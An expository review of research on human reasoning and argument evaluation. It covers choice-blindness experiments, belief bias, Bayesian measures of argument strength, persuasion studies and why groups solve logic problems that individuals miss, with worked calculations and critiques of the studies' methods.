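In the first experiment, the share of valid answers among the 108 participants rose from 41 percent to 63 percent after they saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's. Part of this rise came from the way the experimenters swapped the answers, not from more careful scrutiny. Participants who had been wrong now believed they had given the valid answer, so they only had to keep it to be right. Since 64 participants had been wrong and 44 had been right, a habit of keeping one's supposed answer would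 raise the score by itself.

Trouche and colleagues do not separate this effect from real discrimination, but a calculation from their published counts can do so. Forty-eight of the 108 participants accepted the argument and 60 rejected it. Suppose they had accepted valid and invalid arguments at this same rate. The expected number of valid answers at the end would be

44 × (48/108) + 64 × (60/108) ≈ 19.6 + 35.6 ≈ 55,

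or 51 percent of the participants. So about 10 points of the 22-point improvement would have occurred even if nobody could tell a good argument from a bad one, and only the gap between 51 and 63 percent shows discrimination. In the second experiment the corresponding figures are 43 percent before, 51 percent at a uniform rate, and 64 percent observed. If everyone in the first experiment had simply ignored the argument and kept the answer attributed to them, 59 percent would have been right, which is nearly as good as the actual result.

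The finding that more than half rejected their own argument is also harder to interpret than it seems, because people cling to a supposed opinion even when there is no argument to judge. The same four researchers demonstrated this in a later study. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. On one or two countries they made the same kind of switch as before, presenting a participant's real estimate as another person's and a different number as his own. They measured how far each participant moved:

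weight of advice = |final estimate − supposed own estimate| / |advice − supposed own estimate|.

A participant who believed he had said 70, saw 80 as the advice and settled on 73 would score 0.3. If people had been drawn back to the estimate they really made, they would have scored above 0.5. They averaged 0.39 in the first of four experiments and between 0.22 and 0.29 in the other three, so they stayed closer to the number they thought was theirs. This was just as true when they had to answer as quickly as possible.

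Trouche and colleagues regard this as a form of vigilance too, since other people's interests may differ from one's own and a bare opinion gives little reason to change one's mind. That may be right, but it is different from finding fault with an argument. Some of the people who "rejected" their own argument in the 2016 study may just have kept what they took to be their answer. A participant torn between two answers from the start would do this without holding anyone to a stricter standard.

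None of this explains why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, since a habit of keeping one's answer would lead them to reject both equally. Another possible explanation is that participants who had been wrong saw the valid answer next to their own invalid one and may have recognised it as right without examining the argument. The 2016 article describes no group that saw the two answers without an argument, which would have shown how much difference the argument made.

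### The participants who noticed

About half of the participants said they had noticed the switch, a much higher share than in the study with faces. Trouche and colleagues probably excluded too many people. Only 32 percent of those who claimed to have noticed in the first experiment could pick out the problem where the switch happened, so some of the others may have said yes only because the experimenters had just told them about it. Fear of losing their pay does not seem to have stopped people from saying they had noticed, since reassuring half of the participants in the second experiment made no difference.

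However, participants who had answered correctly were more likely to say they had noticed the trick, and so to be excluded. In the first experiment, 64 percent of them said so, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered incorrectly. In the second, the figures were 61 and 30 percent. People who understood a problem were presumably better at recognising their own solution to it. They were also the most likely to have stood by that solution, so the rate of rejection among people in general may be lower than 56 percent. In the first experiment, 60 of the 234 participants whose responses could be classified, about a quarter, missed the trick and rejected their own argument.

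The effect of the exclusions on the gap between good and bad arguments is less clear. If the excluded participants understood the valid answers best, those who remained may have written weaker arguments for valid answers, or reached those answers partly by luck. They would then reject valid arguments more often than the excluded participants would have, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one. But nobody knows how the participants who noticed the deception would have judged their arguments if they had been deceived.

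*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, suggests that those who missed the switch may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could easily produce a high rate of rejection, since keeping an answer takes no effort, but it does not explain why the same people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

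Some participants may also have been only partly deceived. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) switched people's answers to political statements in Argentina and found that people were less confident in the switched answers even when they had not detected the switch. If something similar happened with the syllogisms, participants held the attributed answer less firmly than one of their own and so accepted the opposing argument more readily. The experiments would then understate how strongly people resist other people's arguments.

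Researchers have reproduced choice blindness many times, but nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2016 experiments on arguments. The closest follow-up is the life-expectancy study, which came from the same team and involved no arguments. The second 2016 experiment did repeat the main result of the first with almost the same figures, but the comparison between good and bad arguments rests on 194 people in all, who each judged one argument.

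### The arguer or the conclusion?

The switch made participants believe both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. They might have judged the argument more strictly because of who wrote it or because they now disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think people are also lax with a stranger's argument when they like its conclusion, and are lax with their own arguments mainly because they always agree with them.

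They base this on research into belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. The standard experiments come from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows that this is true. Evans and colleagues gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic arguments of this kind, told them to assume that the premises were true, and asked whether the conclusion followed. This is how often the students said yes:

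| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students accepted every kind of argument with a believable conclusion equally often. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments 38 points more often than invalid ones. The later experiments show a weaker version of the same pattern. A natural explanation is that people accept a conclusion they like and check the logic only when they don't like it, which is close to selective laziness.

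Evans and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. They had asked some students to think aloud, which showed whether unbelievable conclusions made them go back to the premises. Students went back in 31 percent of cases when the conclusion was unbelievable and 27 percent when it was believable, a difference far too small to account for the results. Even students who discussed the premises were more swayed by belief when an invalid conclusion was believable than when a valid one was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues thought it more likely that students were unsure what to do with a conclusion that the premises permitted but did not prove, or that the "unbelievable" conclusions were not unbelievable enough to influence them as much as the believable ones did.

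A more recent objection is that the measurement can make people look less discerning when they have only become more lenient. If every argument gives a listener some feeling of strength, and he accepts those above a threshold, a believable conclusion might lower the threshold without affecting his ability to tell good arguments from bad. If his feelings of strength follow a bell curve, a listener who accepts 69 percent of valid arguments and 31 percent of invalid ones would accept 95 and 74 percent with a lower threshold. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 38 points to 21 even though his ability had not changed.

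*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies, whose 993 participants had also rated their confidence, to separate how well people judge arguments from how lenient they are. Overall, people were no better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, though the effect of belief seemed to depend on how well a person reasoned. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also attributes the bias to people's readiness to say "valid". *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann) found either no effect of belief on how well people told good arguments from bad or the opposite of the expected effect, depending on the statistical model.

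Belief bias is therefore weak support for the idea that disagreement makes people more discerning, and mostly suggests that it makes them harder to convince. Being harder to convince would explain why participants rejected over half of their own arguments, but probably not the contrast in Trouche's second experiment between writing arguments and judging them. While writing, participants who later missed the trick kept 76 percent of their valid answers and 80 percent of their invalid ones. If they had been as discerning then as they were later, only more lenient, they should have kept about half of the invalid ones. This estimate is rough, because only 19 of them changed their answer while writing, and the article reports no direct test of whether participants became more discerning from one phase to the next.

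The source of an argument can also affect how strictly people judge it, though the evidence is mixed. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to influence how much effort listeners make to understand an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made that effort. But *Beware of vested interests* describes a study by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which people judged syllogisms attributed to a respected member of a community or to a corrupt local politician. People were better at spotting unjustified conclusions from the politician, and about equally good at recognising justified ones from either source. So distrust can make people more careful even when they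 have no stake in the conclusion.

People may be stricter with an argument because they disagree with its conclusion or because they believe someone else made it. To separate these causes, an experimenter could show people their own arguments as a stranger's, without changing the record of their answers, so that they still agreed with the conclusion. If they became stricter than they had been when writing, believing that the argument was someone else's would be enough to cause it. If they stayed as uncritical, disagreement would be the cause, as Trouche and colleagues' account predicts.

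### Why lazy arguments may be efficient

Trouche and colleagues argue that natural selection left people easily satisfied with their own reasons because this saves effort. A speaker can open with a rough argument and improve it once the listener objects, as Mercier illustrates with Martin and Sarah's choice of flat. A listener cannot save effort in the same way, because an argument he fails to check may leave him with a false belief.

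This explains why people offer weaker arguments than they could, but it is less clear why they believe what they say. A speaker could save effort by offering a rough argument while remaining unsure of her conclusion, yet people in the experiments kept wrong answers that they were free to change. To explain this too, the account has to assume that somebody will usually point out the mistake before it does much harm, which is plausible only among people who often talk to each other and disagree.

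The experiments do not test this explanation, because participants wrote their arguments without expecting a reply. They earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, which gave them little reason to polish their arguments, but for the same pay they could still tell good arguments from bad ones later. If laziness is an adaptation to dialogue, people should argue more carefully when they have only one chance to persuade someone than when they know the listener can reply.

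## Can people tell strong arguments from weak ones in everyday disputes?

Trouche and colleagues used logic to decide which arguments in their experiments were good, but this rarely works for everyday disputes. A trial that found no side effects is a reason to believe a drug is safe, even though the drug might still be unsafe. An argument can also be valid but useless. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but it gives nobody a reason to change their mind. To find out whether people judge everyday arguments well, researchers need a standard that allows for degrees of strength.

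### Strength as a change in belief

One standard for judging an argument's strength comes from probability theory. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford express a person's belief in a conclusion as a probability and treat an argument as evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability the person should assign to the conclusion after hearing the argument.

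Suppose that a drug is 50 percent likely to be safe, and that a test finds no harm. A safe drug passes this test nine times in ten. If a harmful drug passes one time in ten, the probability that the drug is safe rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

If a harmful drug passes seven times in ten, it rises only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

Someone could say "the drug is safe because the test found no harm" in both cases, and the premise would be true each time. The argument is weak in the second case because the test would probably have found no harm even if the drug were harmful. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing its probability if the conclusion is true by its probability if the conclusion is false. The ratio is 9 for the good test and about 1.3 for the poor one. Weak evidence can still add up. Ten passes on the poor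 test would raise the probability that the drug is safe to about 93 percent, if the test's mistakes were independent.

A listener's final conviction also depends on how convinced she was beforehand. A single pass on the good test should raise a sceptic's confidence from 10 percent to 50 percent, but that of someone already 90 percent sure only to about 99 percent. Hahn and Oaksford therefore distinguish a listener's final conviction from the change that an argument produces. This distinction explains why "God exists, because God exists" is a bad argument. It changes no one's belief, even though a believer is still convinced after hearing it.

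The same approach explains why some textbook fallacies are persuasive and others absurd. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is an argument from ignorance, and so is the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The ghost argument is much weaker because no test would be likely to detect a ghost, or the lack of one, and because most people already think ghosts are improbable. The strength of a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a step because of where it might lead, depends on how likely and how bad the outcome would be. Hahn and Oaksford point out that "legalizing cannabis will lead to an increase in heroin consumption" is a better argument against legalization than the same claim about reggae music, even if both outcomes are equally likely.

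The calculation can also include how much the listener trusts the speaker. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, assume that an unreliable source is equally likely to offer an argument whether or not its conclusion is true. If a listener thinks there is an even chance that the person reporting the good test is unreliable in this sense, the report should raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50 percent to 70 percent, instead of 90.

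Under this standard, a person's beliefs must be consistent with each other, but the person has to supply the probabilities. Two people who start with different beliefs about the drug can agree on how strong the argument is if they agree on how often harmful drugs pass. But someone who suspects that drug companies hide bad results will find the argument weak, because he expects nearly every drug to pass. His reasoning may follow Bayes' theorem even if he is wrong about the companies.

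### Do people's ratings follow the theory?

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, tested the Bayesian account with short dialogues on two topics. People found an argument more convincing when it rested on fifty tests rather than one, and when the character hearing it already leaned towards its conclusion. They also judged that finding a toxic effect was better evidence of harm than finding none was of safety. This last judgment is correct for many real tests. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and a test detects 70 percent of harmful drugs but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. A drug that the test flags is then 87.5 percent likely to be harmful, while one it doesn't flag is only 75 percent likely to be safe.

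Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, used more natural dialogues with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one, Brenda tells Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial, citing either a non-governmental research body or passers-by interviewed on television. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.58 when the source was reliable and 3.21 when it was not. Whether Adam had earlier been "fairly convinced" of the claim or "sort of believed" it made much less difference (4.47 against 4.32), perhaps because the two descriptions were so similar. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27).

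All these differences were in the direction the theory predicts. However, the experiments varied the number of tests or the quality of the source. They did not vary how often a test misses harm, or check whether the ratings changed by the right amount. Participants in the 2005 study also rated every version of each dialogue, which made it easy to notice that the source had changed. In an ordinary dispute, people hear one version and have to notice for themselves that the source is poor.

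A second experiment examined when people treat silence as evidence. Suppose you ask whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organizer answers that he hasn't said he isn't. This means little if nobody has replied yet, but a lot if everyone has. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and a set of medical notes. In the library case, the students were more willing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.16 out of 10) than to infer that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as on the shelf (4.0). So people take account of what a source would normally include, rather than treating all arguments from silence alike.

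Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the experiments to circular and slippery-slope arguments. Karaslaan and colleagues compared Turkish and English speakers, partly because Turkish verbs have to show whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it. The two groups responded differently to the informant's reliability and to these verb markings, but a Bayesian model fitted both groups well once it allowed them different starting assumptions. This suggests that the groups combine evidence in a similar way, but it does not show that either group's assumptions are accurate.

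Weak evidence for a conclusion sometimes makes people believe it less, although supporting evidence never should. This seems to contradict the theory. Medical Xpress (2011) describes experiments in which people could take $10 or bet on a prediction, such as that the milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date, and win $30 if it came true. People who learned that the fridge had lost power for half an hour were less willing to bet than people who learned nothing. One explanation is that people without evidence think of better reasons of their own.

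Hahn offers a Bayesian explanation for a similar effect, in which faint praise damages the person praised. If a referee says only that James is punctual, the reader may infer that the referee had nothing better to say, and that inference can outweigh the praise. A version of Bayes' theorem that counts such omissions as evidence predicted participants' ratings well without being fitted to them. The explanation works best when somebody has chosen what to mention, and it is less clear why anyone should draw a conclusion from what an experimenter left out of a description of a fridge.

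People judge arguments less reliably when they already know the right answer. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, participants judged how reasonable another person's decision was. The paper attributes part of their ratings to whether that person had turned out to be right, rather than to whether the evidence supported the decision. Participants tracked the evidence better when they saw the numbers as rows of icons.

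### The senior examination

Participants in the Cardiff experiments judged how convinced someone else should be, whereas research on persuasion measures whether arguments change people's own opinions. Mercier and Sperber rely on a 1979 study in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some students heard strong arguments, for example that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed such an exam. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Among students whom the exam would affect, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones.

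In a follow-up, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) also varied who was speaking. According to Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, students with a reason to think about the proposal responded to the strength of the arguments and ignored the speaker's status. The other students were more persuaded by a Princeton professor than by a high-school student, and strong arguments worked no better on them than weak ones.

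Petty and Cacioppo explain this with their elaboration likelihood model, in which people examine arguments when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that listeners are demanding when the outcome matters to them. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, found the pattern in two experiments but describes the earlier results as "somewhat unstable".

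### Were the strong arguments only persuasive ones?

These studies are problematic evidence that people recognise good arguments. Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. Uleman, Kressel and Rim called the reasoning "completely circular" in *Spontaneous inferences provide intuitive beliefs on which reasoning proper depends* (2011), a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article of the same year. Researchers who select arguments because people find them convincing should expect people to find them convincing. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, had already compared the result to discovering that bachelors are unmarried.

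The objection means that the studies alone cannot show that thinking harder leads people to better arguments. It does not undermine the finding about personal relevance, because the definition does not guarantee that students will think harder about an exam they may have to take.

Mercier and Sperber reply that the pretests only confirmed a reasonable judgment about quality. One strong argument cited statistics showing that graduates of schools with the exam earn higher starting salaries, while a weak one was that not holding the exam violated a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks. They think the salary argument gives more support to its conclusion. That seems right, though even this argument has a gap, since schools with the exam might attract abler students.

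*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a check on this reply. Two judges assessed all eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments with a standard list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain the evidence. For the strong arguments, 90 percent of the answers were favourable and 3 percent unfavourable, compared with 71 and 25 percent for the weak ones. This supports Mercier and Sperber, although the judges may have known which arguments were supposed to be strong.

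But the strong arguments gave better evidence that the exam would have some effect, and they also described more attractive effects. Higher salaries are more appealing than an increase in student anxiety, which was the subject of one weak argument. Students might prefer the strong arguments just because they like the effects, without assessing the evidence.

To separate the two, the researchers ran an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. All the students read about the same three benefits of an oral final exam, but half read versions with flawed evidence. For example, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university that introduced the exam, but in the flawed version the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials. Some students read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year, and others read that Leiden would introduce it in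 about ten years.

The flaws made no measurable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned a flaw. They apparently didn't consider that the tutorials might well have raised grades even if the exam was useless. In Bayesian terms, this possibility weakens the argument in the same way that a high pass rate for harmful drugs weakens the test.

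With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. The students who expected to take the exam also felt only slightly more involved than the others. The near absence of critical thoughts is more informative, though the researchers had asked for thoughts about the subject rather than an assessment of the evidence. Like the Cardiff dialogues, the flawed versions included an unreliable source, but each student in this experiment saw only one version. People may be able to rank two arguments side by side and still miss the flaws in either one when they see it alone.

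### Content and structure

In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments* (2011), Maralee Harrell, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the broader objection that researchers often fail to separate the content of an argument from its structure. A listener assesses the content by asking whether the premises are true, and the structure by asking whether they would support the conclusion if they were. A student who doubts that grades rose by 34 percent is questioning the content, while one who suspects that the tutorials caused the rise is questioning the structure. If both say only that they are unconvinced, an experimenter cannot tell which skill each used.

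Harrell thinks untrained people are poor at both. In her own research, college students could find the conclusion of a simple argument but had trouble identifying the premises and explaining how they supported it. She also points to experiments in which people mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning, or reasoned worse when they took part in an argument than when they watched one. Another commentator, Christopher Wolfe, cites research in which 37 percent of college students failed to reject unsupported arguments. He and his colleagues also found that people agreed more with a claim when it came with an absurd reason. One such argument was that Paul should walk to the store because exercise can lead to immortality.

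Mercier and Sperber answer that most of this research tests knowledge about arguments. People can argue well without being able to label premises, just as they can speak a language fluently without being able to say what a verb is. Mercier and Sperber also dispute some of the examples. People who seemed to miss fallacies in a polite conversation were probably being tactful, since they could spot them in a rougher one. Mercier and Sperber expect absurd reasons to work mainly when little is at stake, as in Langer's study of requests.

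The comparison with grammar is a good explanation of why people do poorly on tests that ask them to diagram an argument. It is a weaker explanation of why students accepted unsupported arguments, since the theory predicts that listeners will reject those. Low stakes can't fully explain the poor results either. Harrell notes that training improves people's skills even in college courses, where they already have a reason to do well.

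A different version of her distinction also appears in the Bayesian account. Hahn and Oaksford deny that an argument's logical form determines its strength, because arguments with the same form can be strong or weak depending on what they are about. But a listener still has to judge whether the reported evidence is true and how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. The second judgment often requires background knowledge. For example, someone who doesn't know how often harmful drugs pass a test cannot judge whether a pass is strong evidence that a drug is safe.

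### Scoring quality separately from persuasion

Computer scientists who build tools for finding and ranking arguments have tried to measure an argument's quality by more than its persuasiveness. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) compared ratings based on argumentation theory with people's judgments of which of two arguments was more convincing. The ratings and judgments were correlated, and the theory covered most of the reasons people gave in their own words. This is some evidence that ordinary judgments of convincingness respond to real quality, although it doesn't show whether a convincing argument with a hidden flaw would fool people.

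For *Webis-ArgQuality-20*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) scored 1,271 arguments on 20 topics separately for logical quality, rhetorical quality and contribution to the discussion, based on about 42,000 comparisons between pairs. A researcher could use these scores to pick arguments that are rhetorically good but logically poor, then measure whether they change people's minds. But the scores come from human judges, so they would not reflect any flaw the judges missed. Experimenters can avoid that problem by planting a known flaw, as the Nijmegen researchers did.

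## Why do groups solve reasoning problems that their members fail alone?

Most small groups can solve the Wason selection task, although few of their members could solve it alone. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to college students. About 9 percent of those working alone found the right cards, compared with 70 to 80 percent of those who discussed the problem in groups.

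Mercier and Sperber often cite this result because their theory predicts that people reason best when they argue with others who disagree. But it's unfair to compare a group with a single person, because a group has several chances of including someone who already knows the answer, and that person may only need to speak up.

### How many groups should succeed?

Suppose each person has a probability *p* of solving a problem alone, and an experimenter forms groups of *n* people at random. The probability that a group contains at least one solver is

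1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person independently has a probability *p* of solving a problem alone, the chance that at least one member of a group of five solves it is 41 percent when *p* is 0.1 and 67 percent when *p* is 0.2. So groups could do three to four times as well as individuals just by adopting the right answer whenever a member had it.

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". It is one of several schemes he used to describe how groups turn their members' answers into a joint one. Under "truth supported wins", a correct member needs one ally, and under a majority scheme the most popular answer prevails whether or not it is right. For a group of five, the schemes predict very different rates of success:

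| Scheme | Correct members needed | Groups correct if *p* = 0.1 | Groups correct if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 41% | 67% |
| Truth supported wins | 2 | 8% | 26% |
| Simple majority | 3 | 1% | 6% |

According to Laughlin, the number of correct members a group needs depends on how easily they can demonstrate the answer. He and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986:

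1. The members share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, that determines what counts as a solution.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone explains it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

The bat-and-ball problem meets all four conditions for most adults. Laughlin called such problems intellective, and contrasted them with judgmental ones, such as which of two paintings is better. Many problems fall in between. In Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead's *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), people tried to infer a general rule from examples. One example can prove a proposed rule wrong, but no number of examples can prove it right, because other rules may fit them too. Groups of four rejected implausible rules as well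 as the best of four people working separately, but found the correct rule only as well as the second-best. This is roughly what one would expect if a correct member needed another member's support.

### What does success above the baseline show?

If 9 percent of people solve the selection task alone, 38 percent of five-person groups should contain a solver. For 75 percent of groups to succeed through "truth wins" alone, about 24 percent of individuals would have to be solvers. Some of Moshman and Geil's groups therefore found the solution even though no member had started with it.

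They may have worked out the answer together, with one person seeing why the 7 matters and another seeing why the 4 doesn't. But a member might also have solved the problem alone with a few more minutes. The formula cannot separate these explanations because it includes only what people knew before they started talking.

A result close to the baseline can also be misleading. In Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos's *DeliData* (2021), 500 online groups of two to five people discussed the selection task by text chat. Eleven percent of participants were right before the discussion and 33 percent were right afterwards. About 30 percent of groups this size should have included someone who was right beforehand, so it looks as though these people simply convinced the rest of their groups.

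Members who started with the right answer persuaded fewer people than "truth wins" predicts. When exactly one member had started with the right answer, that person won over at least one other member in only 35 percent of groups. Discoveries during the discussion made up for this shortfall. In 44 percent of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it.

Agreement was also a poor sign of success. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 of these groups and found that 11 percent agreed on the right cards and 13 percent on the wrong ones. The rest did not agree, partly because about a fifth of participants never posted a message. Shao also replaced the participants with language models that started from the same answers. Among groups in which every human had spoken,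 51 percent of the human groups and 85 or 96 percent of the simulated ones reached full agreement, depending on the model's settings. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, the version that agreed more often settled on a wrong answer in 74 percent of all groups.

### Discussion compared with silence

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether people need to talk or only to see each other's answers. They divided 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25 and gave each group the bat-and-ball problem and the married-person problem. The students first worked alone for a few minutes. In six groups, they then discussed the problem with their neighbours and tried to reach a consensus. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak. Everyone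 wrote down an answer each minute.

In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of about 2.5 per minute on both problems. In the silent groups, the odds hardly rose on the married-person problem. They rose by about 16 percent per minute on the bat-and-ball problem, no faster than when the students had worked alone. The right answer spread through one group in which only 2 of 14 students had it at first, and another in which only 3 of 24 did. Most of the students who were wrong had been very sure of their answers.

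Extra time and copying cannot explain this difference, because the silent groups also had extra time and their members could easily copy their neighbours. But the discussions seem to have relied on someone already having the answer. One group that talked had no solver at the start, and it finished with no correct answers.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the discussion condition with much larger groups at a science festival in 11 French towns. The share of correct answers rose from 12 to 84 percent on the married-person problem and from 41 to 91 percent on the bat-and-ball problem. The majority was right in 2 of the 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards. The study had no silent groups, but its participants were far more varied than a class of psychology students. Mercier and Claidière also write that every group in the Lyon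 experiment ended with a correct majority, but the original report describes a group that stayed at zero correct answers.

### Passing an argument along

An answer can spread through a room of a hundred people only if those who have just been convinced can convince others. Claidière and colleagues tested this online with chains of written arguments about the married-person problem. Thirty people wrote the first arguments. Later participants answered the problem, read a correct argument from the previous generation, and could then change their answer and write their own argument. After eight generations, the arguments were as convincing as they had been at the beginning.

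People seem to have rebuilt the argument rather than memorised it. In a further experiment, some participants read only a fragment, such as a remark that Linda's marital status doesn't matter. Fragments changed the minds of 22 percent of those who had started with the usual wrong answer, compared with 50 percent for a full argument. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by a fragment then wrote out the complete argument, including the steps the fragment had left out.

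The chains make transmission look easier than it is. At every step, the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments by people who had just changed their minds. Outside the laboratory, nobody removes the bad ones. Claidière and colleagues therefore also simulated a population in which 10 percent of each generation find the answer alone, and the rest hear *N* arguments from the previous generation. If at least one of these is correct, the listener understands it and can pass it on with probability *t*. The share *x* of people who have the correct argument then settles where

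*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *t* × [1 − (1 − *x*)^*N*].

If everyone hears one argument and *t* is 0.5, *x* is only 18 percent. With three arguments it is about half.

In the experiment with fragments, though, only 33 percent of the people who read a complete argument both changed their answer and wrote a complete argument themselves. If *t* is 0.33, *x* cannot exceed 40 percent however many arguments people hear. Yet more than 80 percent of the festival visitors ended up with the right answer. Many of them may not have been able to explain it. Conversation probably helped too, because people who don't follow an argument can say what they don't understand and hear the point put differently, which they can't do when reading.

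### Other explanations

Trying harder when others are watching does not seem to explain why people succeed in groups, since the silent students in Lyon also sat among classmates who could see their answers and had the same instruction to reach a consensus. If talking worked mainly by making people concentrate, the group with no solver should also have improved, although this is only one group.

The members might instead defer to whoever seems cleverest. Claidière and colleagues tested deference to a majority and to authority online. When participants learned which answer 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen, none switched to the correct answer, even when the majority had chosen it. Authority had more effect. Among participants who had been wrong, 39 percent accepted the right answer when the experimenters simply stated it, and 78 percent did when the experimenters added an argument. But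 only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the bare answer could justify it fully, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it after also reading the argument.

Deference can therefore spread an answer from an expert to her listeners, but they will struggle to convince anyone else. It also cannot explain how the online groups found the answer when no member had it at first. Group members may also be swayed by a speaker's confidence, though Trouche, Sander and Mercier concluded in 2014 that arguments explained more of the success of such groups.

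The hardest result for a purely argumentative explanation comes from Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007). They replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to the pooling of information and to payoffs that gave participants feedback. So people can learn from one another without cooperating in a discussion. However, few people in an ordinary disagreement learn from a payment whether they were right.

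Most of these experiments used students or online workers in Western countries. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso report in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) that in Japan, which has a reputation for discouraging open disagreement, success on the selection task rose from 20 percent when people worked alone to 63 percent in groups. Another team found benefits from argument in an indigenous Maya population. The effect evidently doesn't depend on a Western habit of debate, although a few samples cannot show that it is universal.

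People don't expect discussion to help this much. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning to predict how individuals and groups would do on the selection task. All of them underestimated the improvement, even when they had just solved the problem in a group.

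### Problems on which groups do little better

Logic problems do not always produce such large gains. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked 115 psychology students in Argentina whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms followed from their premises. The students answered alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Overall accuracy rose from 71 percent alone to 78 percent in groups, but the change depended on the kind of argument:

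| Kind of argument | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 83% | 98% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63% | 88% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 51% | 44% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 88% | 83% |

Neither decline on invalid arguments was statistically significant. But the groups called all four kinds of argument valid more often than individuals did, so part of their success with valid arguments came from a greater readiness to call any argument valid. This readiness was not the only cause, because the groups accepted about 20 percentage points more of the valid arguments and only about 6 points more of the invalid ones.

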